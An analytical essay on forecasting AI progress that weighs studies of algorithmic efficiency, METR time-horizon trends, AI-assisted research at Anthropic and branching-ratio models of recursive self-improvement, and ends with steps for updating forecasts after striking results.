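Researchers often measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to reach the 2012 standard of image recognition fell 44-fold by 2019, a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. These overall figures don't show whether the gains came steadily or in a few steps.

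Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contributions of individual improvements. They removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

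They then trained models of different sizes and found that one change, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, became more valuable as models grew. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one word at a time, while Transformers, introduced in 2017, process many words at once. They also calculated the benefit of a 2022 correction to how developers split computing between larger models and more data, and found that it also grows with scale.

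| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 computing levels | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms. The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. If many small improvements made up the whole difference, the two large ones would still account for 72% of the gain, down from 88%.

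The extrapolation is a bigger worry because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading models in 2023 had many billions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible, so the two studies' findings conflict. I would trust the experiments more on this point because they compare designs directly.

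The study stops in 2023 and leaves out improvements in training data. It also leaves out "reasoning" models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in the computing used for training, which would make it another large step.

A few innovations in AI methods therefore matter far more than the rest, but this doesn't mean they cluster in time. The large steps here date from 2017, 2022 and 2024, and three dates are far too few to tell whether such steps come in runs.

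### Why a trend already includes past breakthroughs

Large, infrequent innovations can still produce a smooth record of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to Transformers brought a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 computing levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. This one invention kept adding to measured progress for years because developers kept training larger models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a long record of this kind by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their model, the expected score on a benchmark is

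1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain. Estimates ranged from no fall to 50-fold, depending on which family of models they used for calibration. They assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, which the Transformer experiments contradict.

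A forecaster who extends such a trend already assumes future breakthroughs. Suppose an index of AI capability has risen by 10 points a year, with half of the rise from small improvements and half from breakthroughs. Each breakthrough adds 10 points, and one comes every two years on average. A new breakthrough then lifts the index to 110 when the trend line is at 100. The table shows three ways to extend the forecast from there.

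| Assumption | In one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| Progress came early, and the index returns to the old line | 110 | 130 |
| The jump lasts, and growth continues at 10 points a year | 120 | 140 |
| Growth has doubled to 20 points a year | 130 | 170 |

A forecaster could also get 130 for next year by starting from 110, adding the usual 10 points, and then adding another 10 because breakthroughs seem to come in runs. But the usual 10 points already include the average contribution of breakthroughs, so the extra 10 counts them twice. Adding it makes sense only if the trend has become steeper and the forecaster is still using the old one.

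### Has the trend bent?

Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain probably rose in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This 1.95-fold rise fell just short of their threshold for reporting an acceleration. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A reported acceleration therefore multiplies the odds of a real one by at most 2.6, which would raise a 10% chance to about 23%.

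More evidence comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each model well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time experts need. Models are usually several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon usually spends much less than two hours on a two-hour task.

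The next table combines estimates from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) with the latest estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
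| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | About 110 days (3.6 months) | 10-fold |

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At the long-run pace, they would have reached about seven hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the gap is large.

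The growth rate of METR's AI time horizons seems to be measured better than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which at the current pace would shift a forecast date by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

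A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This might explain some of the earlier growth, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already past 30 minutes.

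Acceleration is harder to find outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it in three measures, all concentrated in those two areas. Developers can check answers in these areas automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success. Another measure showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule it out.

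AI's performance on real work also seems to lag behind its performance on tests. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, projections from METR's data give horizons 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If both horizons grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than the projections, so the delay may be getting longer.

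The evidence for a bend is therefore strong for tasks with checkable answers and fairly weak for other work. The bend may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis that also put growth at about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November estimate shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

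### AI that improves AI

A better model can help researchers build the next one, which would be self-excitation. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

This share doesn't directly show how much faster research has become. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and people spent all their time on the rest, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The speedup could be higher if Claude also helps with the remaining work, or lower if its work needs a lot of checking. Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck, so extra code brings little extra research.

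After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR staff concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

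Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published scores and found that a one-time jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. Time horizons somewhat support the lower figures, since their doubling time fell only from 135 to about 110 days after mid-2025, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. That comparison is loose because it covers public models and different tasks.

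If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, about 41% of current progress would not be happening without it. In a steady self-exciting process, this share would equal the branching ratio. But AI's contribution is growing quickly, so 0.41 is at best an estimate of the ratio's current value.

Whether the ratio could exceed 1 depends on a chain of effects that Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages. One can give each stage a number, holding the supply of computing fixed:

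- *a* is how many times research labor doubles when AI capability doubles.
- *b* is how many times total research effort doubles when research labor doubles.
- *c* is how many times AI capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The branching ratio is then the product *abc*, so a modest change in one stage can determine whether progress slows down or speeds up. Suppose AI does all the research, with *a* = 1.2 and *c* = 1. If scarce computing limits experiments and *b* is 0.6, the ratio is 0.72, and each doubling of capability takes about 21% longer than the one before. If *b* is 0.9, the ratio is 1.08, and each doubling takes about 5% less time than the one before.

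Davidson thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence that *a* is larger than expected, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful research labor. The assessment is weaker evidence about *b*, because more labor has already sped up research without a shortage of computing, but the shortage could come later. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence.

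For the ratio to exceed 1, AI would have to do nearly all of the research, including choosing which questions to pursue. Otherwise the remaining human work would limit the effect of better models. New ideas also could not become harder to find too quickly, and they would have to work without much larger training runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how the need for larger training runs could hold back progress. In an extreme case, capability is

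min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing until T grows. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the past. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, so with fixed computing they might find other kinds.

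### How forecasters read the evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast the most. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. Three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

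| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

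The best argument for their view is that three of these four methods assume no further speed-up from AI doing research, so the forecast doesn't require a branching ratio above 1. Their own model had also given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. But the methods rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts. If the true speed-up is 1.2 or 1.3 times, the most aggressive dates lose much of their support.

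AI forecasts have a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate later revised to 75%. Most other forecasters underestimated progress. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics were among those who underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

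Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of human and organizational change will determine how quickly those capabilities have effects. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November tests support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Choosing a research direction is also an open-ended task, so weakness at such tasks may keep the branching ratio below 1. However, METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and the gap can widen even while performance on both kinds of task improves.

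Another view is that computing power sets the pace of AI progress. The best support for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, because the largest gains in their reconstruction depended on ever larger training runs. If that is still true, the supply of chips will limit progress however many AI researchers there are. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold a year in 2023.

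But capabilities sped up while growth in chip sales slowed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this view. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains, and that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. The stronger version of the view therefore applies to *b*, the stage where extra researchers may have to wait for computing. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which suggests that computing may not hold back progress at this stage immediately.

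These views are all compatible with rapid progress on checkable tasks in 2027. They conflict more about later years, mainly over whether that progress will spread to open-ended research and whether it can then continue without much more computing power.

### Updating after a striking result

Early in 2026, a METR researcher predicted a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks, new results made this look much too low, as the researcher explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In November, METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models using new tasks. Because the tasks had changed, this doesn't settle which forecast was better, but the original may have been fairly good.

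A forecaster can reduce the risk of overreacting by taking the same steps after every striking result:

1. Look up what the old forecast implied for today. A famous result that falls within the expected range is no reason to change the trend.
2. Check whether the developers used more attempts, a larger budget or easier tasks than before.
3. If the result holds up, start the forecast from the new level but keep the old growth rate.
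4. Raise the growth rate only if later results also beat the old trend, or if there is a separate reason to expect faster progress, such as a new training method. Give some weight to a slowdown as well.
5. Count each piece of evidence once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several people who changed their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic, but their revisions are mostly reactions to the same evidence.
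6. For dates further away, model the effect of AI research separately, with a range of branching ratios that includes values below 1.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the time horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. If it is now 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, this will take about 22 months. A month later, a new model reaches 54 hours instead of the 33 the trend predicted. Starting from the new level brings the date forward by 2.6 months and leaves 19 months to go. Allowing a 20% chance that the doubling time has fallen to 2.5 months would lower the average wait to about 17.6 months. Adding an extra doubling for momentum would cut it to 15 months, but no evidence supports doing so. If the doubling time instead returned to seven months, the wait would be about 36 months, so the forecast depends much more on how long the forecaster expects the current pace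 to last than on the new result.
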